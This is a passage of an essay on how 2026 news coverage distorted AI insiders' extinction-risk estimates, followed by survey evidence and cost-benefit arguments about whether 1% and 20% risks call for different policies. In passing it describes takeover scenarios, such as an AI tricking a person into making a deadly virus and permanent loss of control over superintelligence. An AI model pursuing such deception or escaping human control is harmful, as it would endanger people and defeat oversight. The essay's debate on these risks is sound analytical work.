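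These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can give a sensible estimate, it is unclear why 1% is foolish and 10% is not. Hinton's best defence is that 1% implies 99% confidence that humanity will survive something it has never faced, which ignorance cannot justify. But ignorance does not justify 10% either. Someone who thinks killing every human would require a long series of unlikely steps can arrive at 1% without claiming to understand superintelligence.

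Hinton has been blunter about such numbers elsewhere. He told CNN that people who estimate these probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling," a remark Axios quoted that week beside his earlier estimate of 10–20%. He was therefore agreeing that Hubinger's number was a reasonable guess. His agreement is not independent confirmation, since neither man described a method that someone else could repeat.

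Hinton was more definite about timing. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, quotes him as saying that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer. Shortening a timetable like this raises the probability a person gives to extinction within a decade, even if their view of the overall danger stays the same.

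### Ten years became four

Reporters were quoting together posts that used two similar-sounding time frames. In September 2026, "the end of the decade" was about four years away, while "the next decade" meant about ten years.

The Irish Times made the largest error. Its columnist asked why anyone should invest in a pension when there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and credited this forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. Hubinger's estimate covered the years to about 2036. He also still worked at Anthropic, and the person newspapers called a whistleblower was Coxon, who had given no number. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would amount to about 4% by the 2030 World Cup, less than half the columnist's figure. Hubinger has not said how he would spread the risk over the decade, so his figure for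 2030 is unknown.

The Los Angeles Times reported the estimate correctly in its article but not in the summary above it. According to the summary, "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" put the chance at more than 10% "this decade". This attributed one researcher's estimate to several people and shortened its time frame by about six years.

Other reports were imprecise about the dates but did not attach the number to the wrong date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", just above quotations that gave three different time limits. This is a fair paraphrase of Coxon and Marks but not of Hubinger. Scripps News said "people in the artificial intelligence industry" believed AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which can mean by 2030 or within ten years. The Chinese report attributed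 Hubinger's number to Coxon and called Coxon a safety researcher, though his job had been to make models more capable.

### The outcome changed too

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported on Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had just joined the company's board. Under that headline, the article quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Losing control could lead to extinction or to severe disempowerment. Another of his statements, which Axios printed, is closer to the headline, though it is conditional and refers to most people rather than everyone. He expected people to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, in which case "most people could die".

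Nolan quoted Marks as saying that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, but left out his bracketed words about similarly bad outcomes. Writers have often shortened the ESPAI question in the same way.

Headlines can differ much more from the forecasts they report. Saeri and colleagues' expert forecast, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, counted a disaster as a catastrophe if it killed a million people (about one in 8,300 worldwide) or cost $100 billion, but the forecast appeared under a headline about the end of humanity.

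The coverage also erred in the reassuring direction. An Axios explainer said researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That is literally true of Hubinger's estimate but greatly understates it. Many sceptics would accept a non-zero chance, and his post made news because he put the chance at 10%.

Several outlets included the important details, using no more than a sentence or two for each. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* opened by attributing the belief to one named researcher and included the words "within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that Anthropic itself had not assigned a probability to extinction and that Hubinger considered today's models low-risk. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* made both points and also noted that nobody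 could independently verify Coxon's claim about what executives say in private.

Even careful reports tended to describe a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, this means a 10% chance that AI will be able to do it, which is a weaker claim. Hubinger almost certainly meant a 10% chance that it happens, though the reports' wording is understandable because his post joins the two phrases so closely.

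### Laughter and alarm inside the companies

The BBC looked for people in the industry who disagreed with the warnings and spoke to several who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, a summary of its report on the Albanian site Mesazhi. They doubted that AI would cause mass death, and some reacted to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

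The jokes are weak evidence that people thought the risk was low, however. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a company that does safety research, told the BBC that people joked partly because the warnings were so old. He said employees had been discussing for years the idea that AI would kill everyone.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, points the other way. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees of leading AI companies and saw an internal Anthropic chat in which one employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying." Six sources said that workers were urging executives to pause development. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote publicly that he was worried AI would kill everyone. These people joked as well, some about having lost count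 of the open letters they had signed.

Both reports can be accurate because each needed only a few sources. If 5% of a company's 5,000 staff were terrified and another 5% found the whole subject ridiculous, each group would have 250 people. A reporter could fill a long article from either group without meeting anyone from the other 90%. Anonymous quotations can show that a view exists inside the laboratories, which is worth knowing if someone has denied it, but not how common it is.

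The physician Vinay Prasad makes the case about selection more sharply in *There will always be an AI whistleblower*. He supposes that people who think a tool is powerful will expect it to do a lot of good and a lot of harm, with some variation between them. In his account, the most worried person is the most likely to resign and is the one journalists mainly want to talk to. He writes that it is unsurprising to find two dozen people in AI over three years who say it will kill everyone, but asks, "what does the average employee believe?"

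Selection bias is a reasonable concern with Coxon. It is less of a concern with Hubinger and Marks, who stayed in their jobs, although people with something alarming to say are presumably more likely to post. Selection can also reduce the number of worried insiders, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work at a company building it. Those who do work there have a financial reason to believe that things will turn out well.

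Of all the posts, Marks's remark about seniority comes closest to describing how opinion is distributed. If he is right about the companies, they differ from the wider field. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 48% of researchers with at least 20 years' experience gave a probability of 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Senior staff at a laboratory may be more worried because they see more of what unreleased models can do. Another explanation at Anthropic is that its founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreement over these risks, so people who joined early are likely to be both senior and worried, regardless of what they have learned since.

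Later in September, the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former laboratory staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as Reuters reported in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented, problems Palisade itself discloses. Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The article compares the videos with the December 2024 ESPAI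 survey, which received 1,489 answers.

A warning that spreads this widely can also make agreement look greater than it is. Lichtenberg uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's post drew about 16 times as many views as Leike's, although the message was nearly the same and Leike was more senior. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon reached people who were already angry about data centres and electricity prices. The number of views therefore reflects the public's mood in September 2026 and is almost no evidence of how many experts agreed.

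### Marketing, missing mechanisms and borrowed authority

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, and that it is time to challenge it. Companies have certainly amplified the story, but people were arguing about it online in the 1990s, long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Academics and industry researchers also gave the same median on the ESPAI extinction questions, which is hard to explain if the industry invented the fear.

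Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, made a more limited charge. She told the BBC that she was "shocked" by the warnings and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The charge does not fit Coxon well, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. A higher share price would therefore have earned him nothing. Suspicion of Hubinger and Marks is more reasonable because they were still employees, though "we do not yet have a plan" is an unusual message for attracting investors. Mary Phuong of DeepMind, who appears in the Palisade videos, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

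Motives would matter more if the figures came from evidence that only insiders could see. Anthropic's August risk assessment, which International Business Times also describes, rated the risk that its AI research systems would lead to catastrophic harm as low, but with less confidence than before. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, so his 10% depends on a forecast about systems nobody has built, about which he has no private data.

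Other critics asked how an AI would carry out the killing. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that designing a deadly virus is like building with Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and environment all have to be right, he said, and if it were simple, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that he found it easy to imagine a strategic AI tricking a person into making the virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. His reply addresses how an AI without hands could get a virus made, but not Xing's doubt about whether the design would work. Believers in superintelligence will say it could solve that too, but neither side can test what a superintelligence could do.

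Coxon conceded some of this. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes him as saying that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to work on it. The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk. He thinks the arguments are science fiction and that laboratories like them because they help with recruitment.

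Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to the number itself. Gold argues that people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead take it for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Narayanan makes a similar objection to using such probabilities in policy. Hubinger did write "I personally think", which labels the figure about as clearly as a short post allows, and the outlets that dropped those words deserve much of the blame. But his job title appeared with the number nearly everywhere, and it gives the guess more authority than his knowledge of alignment can justify.

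Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a book about prediction, told The Irish Times that forecasts are guesses influenced by what people want. She thinks estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless", but that superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. The column makes her preference for superforecasters seem better supported than it is, because it attributes the 2022 persuasion tournament's figure of 0.38% for extinction from AI by the end of the century to superforecasters and other experts together. That figure was the superforecasters' median alone. The column omits the AI experts' median, which was 3%.

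### Fifty-nine leaders and two small polls

Survey results depend strongly on who is surveyed. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The closest ESPAI question, about the same pair of outcomes within 100 years, had a median of 5% in 2023. Some of that fivefold difference may come from the years between the surveys, but probably not most of it, since ESPAI's general question, which had no time limit, had a median of 10% in December 2024.

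Hubinger's view would hardly stand out among those 59 people, half of whom gave an estimate of at least 25%, although his deadline is much earlier than theirs. A journalist who calls safety leaders for comment will hear similar estimates repeatedly and could sincerely conclude that experts agree. The survey cannot show how much these high estimates reflect a good knowledge of the arguments and how much they reflect the conviction that drew many of the respondents to the field.

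In the autumn, newspapers and websites asked researchers outside this circle about the risk. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers. Some considered the risk high, some considered it low, and others said that nobody can estimate it.

This seems to support the two-camp reading, with abstainers as a third camp, although the labels "high" and "low" can make a continuous spread look like separate groups. The abstainers are the more useful finding because most surveys of extinction risk have no category for them.

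The survey had only 50 respondents, so the sizes of the groups are very imprecise estimates. Even if the newspaper had drawn its sample at random, a group with a third of the answers could represent anything from about 20% to 46% of Nordic researchers. The respondents also all came from one region and answered while the warnings were in the news.

The October Cybernews poll of 103 published researchers is only slightly more precise. It found that 30.4% thought a major risk from self-improving AI was very plausible, but sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. Few researchers dismissed the risk outright, which fits the shared-concern reading, but "plausible" is as vague as Coxon's "could". Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 20% might both call it somewhat plausible.

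Neither poll can show whether the events of the summer and autumn changed anyone's mind, because neither has answers from the same people before and after. The LEAP panel probably still provides the best evidence collected in 2026, but its answers predate the Hugging Face incident and concern catastrophe rather than extinction. The newest ESPAI answers are even older. No survey of AI researchers of comparable size seems to have covered extinction since the warnings.

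## Whether 1% and 20% call for the same response

No survey can show whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 20%, so it matters whether the two figures would lead to different decisions. People who favour the shared-concern reading often assume they would not. Bengio told Fortune (2025) that events like extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance is unacceptable. A commenter on Hanania's article wrote that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because either way the aim should be to make the risk many times smaller.

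That is right about cheap precautions but wrong about expensive ones, and the argument does not reach some experts at all.

### Expected deaths, aircraft and reactors

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, and a 20% chance means 1.66 billion. Even the lower figure is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. These figures are averages over possible futures, not forecasts, because extinction would kill everyone if it happened.

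Regulators insist on far lower risks in other industries. American and European aviation authorities expect any single fault that could bring down an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A person who spent a century in the air would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of experiencing a given fault of this kind. For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A 1% risk of extinction over a century is about the same rate, one in 10,000 per year, but most core accidents kill few people or none.

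These comparisons are a good reason to take a 1% risk seriously, but they don't show how much to give up to avoid it, because people are inconsistent about risk. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*. His example was that people think flying is more dangerous than driving, when the opposite is true. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is about 1%, and hardly anyone wants to ban cars. Road deaths don't end the species, but people accept them partly because cars are useful, and many experts expect AI to be more useful.

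### The price at which the two part

Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would expect it to remove half a percentage point, and someone who puts it at 20% would expect it to remove ten points. The measure is therefore worth up to 0.5% of what is at stake to the first person and up to 10% to the second. Both should support it if it requires giving up less than 0.5% of the stakes, and both should oppose it if it requires giving up more than 10%. Between those limits, only the second person should support it.

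Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, if the risk of extinction is 1%, halving it is worth $50,000 per American, or about seven months of the country's output per head. If the risk is 20%, halving it is worth $1 million per American, or nearly 12 years of output per head.

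Research and testing cost far less than either sum. Spending 0.1% of American output on them for ten years would cost about $850 per person, and would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. Whether people put the risk at 1% or 20%, they should want this spending if they think it has a real chance of working.

A long pause in AI development is different because it could delay technology that would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and a pause would halve the risk of extinction. The pause would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lasted up to eight months when the risk is 1%, or up to 13 years when the risk is 20%. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, these limits are ten times longer, at nearly seven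 years and more than a century. So a person who puts the risk at 1% can support a fairly long pause only if they expect modest benefits from AI.

The argument fails for people who put the risk at or near zero. Someone who puts it at one in a million should pay up to $5 per American to halve it, which would not cover the research programme. Those who answer 0%, as a quarter of respondents did on one ESPAI question in 2022, have no reason to pay anything.

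The calculation also needs the risk without the measure, which people rarely report. Another of Hanania's commenters pointed out that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Someone who says 1% because they expect strict rules and someone who says 20% may agree about the risk without those rules. Citing that 1% as a reason not to have the rules would be a mistake.

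### How much to spend at 1%

The economist Charles Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He leaves future generations out of his main calculation. In his model, if the risk over the next decade or so is 1%, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national output each year. The amount is zero for a risk of 0.1%, 8.3% for a risk of 0.5%, and 23.2% for a risk of 2%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of its output while limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

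The high figures do not seem to follow from his assumptions. He assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but the spending comes to about $134,000 per person. The formula appears to include the cost of one year's spending instead of ten. With the cost corrected, the optimal spending in the same model is zero at a 1% risk and about 23% of output a year at a 20% risk.

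The correction doesn't show that spending is wasteful when the risk is 1%, because the result depends on a guess about how much the money would lower the risk. Spending 1% of output a year for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 1% to just over 0.9%. Early spending on a neglected problem could easily lower it further. Jones's more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most cases, may therefore be right. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact right number.

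Giving weight to future generations would make the gap between 1% and 20% matter less. If extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives, then 0.5% of what is at stake is worth more than the present generation could ever pay, and both people should support almost any measure that works. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this conclusion goes too far, because a democratic government can't ask its citizens to accept extreme costs for people who may never exist. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now.

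### If AI would also save lives

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. His answers depend on what those benefits are and on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In the table, "fast growth" means that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

| Assumed benefits and values | Highest risk worth taking | Decision at 1% | Decision at 20% |
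|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, same lifespans | 4.9% | Use AI | Do not use it |
| Fast growth, death rate halved | 29% | Use AI | Use AI |
| Unlimited income, same lifespans, more weight on the future, extra income loses value faster | 0.9% | Do not use it | Do not use it |

The same two people can therefore both go ahead, both refuse, or disagree, without either changing their estimate of the risk. Longer lives make so much difference because they are the same kind of good as survival, whereas even unlimited income adds little for people who are already comfortable.

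In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio rejects this kind of trade-off. He argues that doubling life expectancy would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying, and that it would be better to find the cure for cancer a little later. He gives no figure for that risk. In Jones's model, where halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the trade-off is worthwhile up to a risk of 29%. Part of the disagreement is moral. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction much worse. Tom Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

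The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more willing to take risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people alive today, who can expect to live another 40 years on average. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% would both launch.

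If waiting makes AI safer, estimates of 1% and 20% lead to different decisions. The table shows how long it is best to wait under Bostrom's model, depending on the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 8 months |
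| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 90% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years |

With 40 years left on average, a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 2.5% in this model. A 1% risk from AI is smaller than that, so even a one-year delay that removed it completely would lead to more deaths than it prevented. At 20%, a one-year delay that halves the risk removes ten percentage points, far more than the 2.5 points lost to deaths during that year. These waits are much shorter than the 13-year limit above because they are the best waits, while the limit is the longest acceptable one.

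Bostrom stresses that his paper leaves out important considerations, and the largest is future generations. His conclusion also depends on the promise of 1,400 years of life, for which there is no more evidence than for the risk of extinction. But his paper shows that a person can put the risk at 1%, care only about saving lives, and still want superintelligence as soon as possible.

### The case against using the numbers

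This arithmetic assumes that 1% and 20% are meaningful estimates. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in an essay they published on their site, AI as Normal Technology, in July 2024 and again in autumn 2026. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "an expert said 10%" is not one. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, officials would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three kinds of evidence a forecaster could offer, and find all of them missing for AI.

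One basis for a probability is past frequency. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A tested model could substitute for past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and how governments behave, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

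A good record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster who says 1% is exaggerating the risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. Both always know the true probability of an event, but one never goes below 1%, and so says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

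That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

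They also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show that one belongs among those who work on safety. A widely used scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens, but barely penalizes overestimates of rare events, so an unsure forecaster does best to guess high.

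People also disagree about how alarming a given number is. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They write that experts put exact-looking figures on vague fears, and that officials then read those figures as vague fears again.

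However, they accept much of the reasoning in the arguments for action, even though they reject the 1% estimate. If the risk of a catastrophe that killed billions really were 1%, they write, governments should increase spending on prevention by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and advise against restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely.

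The thought experiment gives much more reason to distrust 1% than 20%. If a forecaster gives 20% to thirty events, about six should happen, and if only one does, the forecaster is almost certainly too pessimistic. An ordinary track record can therefore reveal large exaggerations, although skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction. The doubt about 1% is a problem for anyone who argues that 1% is enough to act on, because that answer may stand for a far smaller probability.

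Their policy advice is less well supported. They leave aside why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. But the claim that restrictions would increase the risk is itself a judgement about the probability of extinction. A commenter on the essay objected that people can't be confident about what raises the risk if nobody can estimate it.

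### Decisions without a number

The break-even arithmetic supports Grace's point that policy already rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. A government that rejects a measure costing 0.5% of what is at stake, though it believes the measure would halve the risk, is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Because the government hasn't stated that estimate, nobody can criticise it.

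Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may refuse for reasons of principle, such as a duty not to restrict people on speculative grounds. This position is coherent, but it does not reduce the risk, and citizens could reasonably ask how large the risk would have to be to override the principle.

AI Impacts suggests that the best response to its rough estimates is often more thorough study of the problems they point to. Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is even a useful start on that work, and describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider that people would want it in laptops and game consoles. Its forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of extinction was exactly 7% would still not know whether testing, a treaty or a pause would reduce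 it.

### What an outsider can infer from a divided field

Hanania is right that outsiders have no expert consensus to defer to on the size of the risk. But they can still defer to experts on whether the problem deserves more work, since the 2023 extinction statement and the large ESPAI majorities for safety research concern that question.

Yudkowsky and Soares see the disagreement as a sign of an immature science, which they say is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies to physicists who grow larger and larger explosives while still disputing why they explode. This is a good reason not to be comforted by the disagreement. It also counts against their own near-certainty, because if nobody understands these systems well, nobody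 can be sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Bengio thinks people exaggerate the division. According to GZERO Media, he says he and LeCun disagree about when the danger will come and whether industry can contain it, but agree that it is possible. This is too little agreement to base a policy on, because someone who puts the risk at one in a million also thinks it is possible. Bengio makes a better argument in his essay, where he says that with so much at stake, people who see nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence.

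Simple averaging supports his point. An outsider who gives equal weight to an expert who says 1% and an expert who says 20% gets 10.5%. Replacing the 1% with zero lowers the average only to 10%. Even then, the outsider would have to give the worried expert less than one-twentieth of the weight to get below 1%, which requires great confidence that the worried expert is wrong. Disagreement therefore favours caution even for someone who finds the sceptics more convincing.

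The same method can be misused, because anyone can pull the average up by naming an extreme figure. An expert who says 99.9% adds about one percentage point even if the outsider gives them only a hundredth of the weight, so outsiders have to judge whose opinion deserves weight. They should treat disagreement about AI's benefits the same way. An outsider who takes Bengio's warnings seriously because he might be right has the same reason to consider Bostrom's hope of much longer lives, even though the warnings support a pause and the hope weighs against one.

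They conflict much less over measures that would have few drawbacks if the sceptics are right. For example, Bengio wants independent organisations to examine the companies' safety methods. Such tests can also find ordinary faults, so they would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero. They therefore meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, and nobody has to choose between 1% and 20% to support them.
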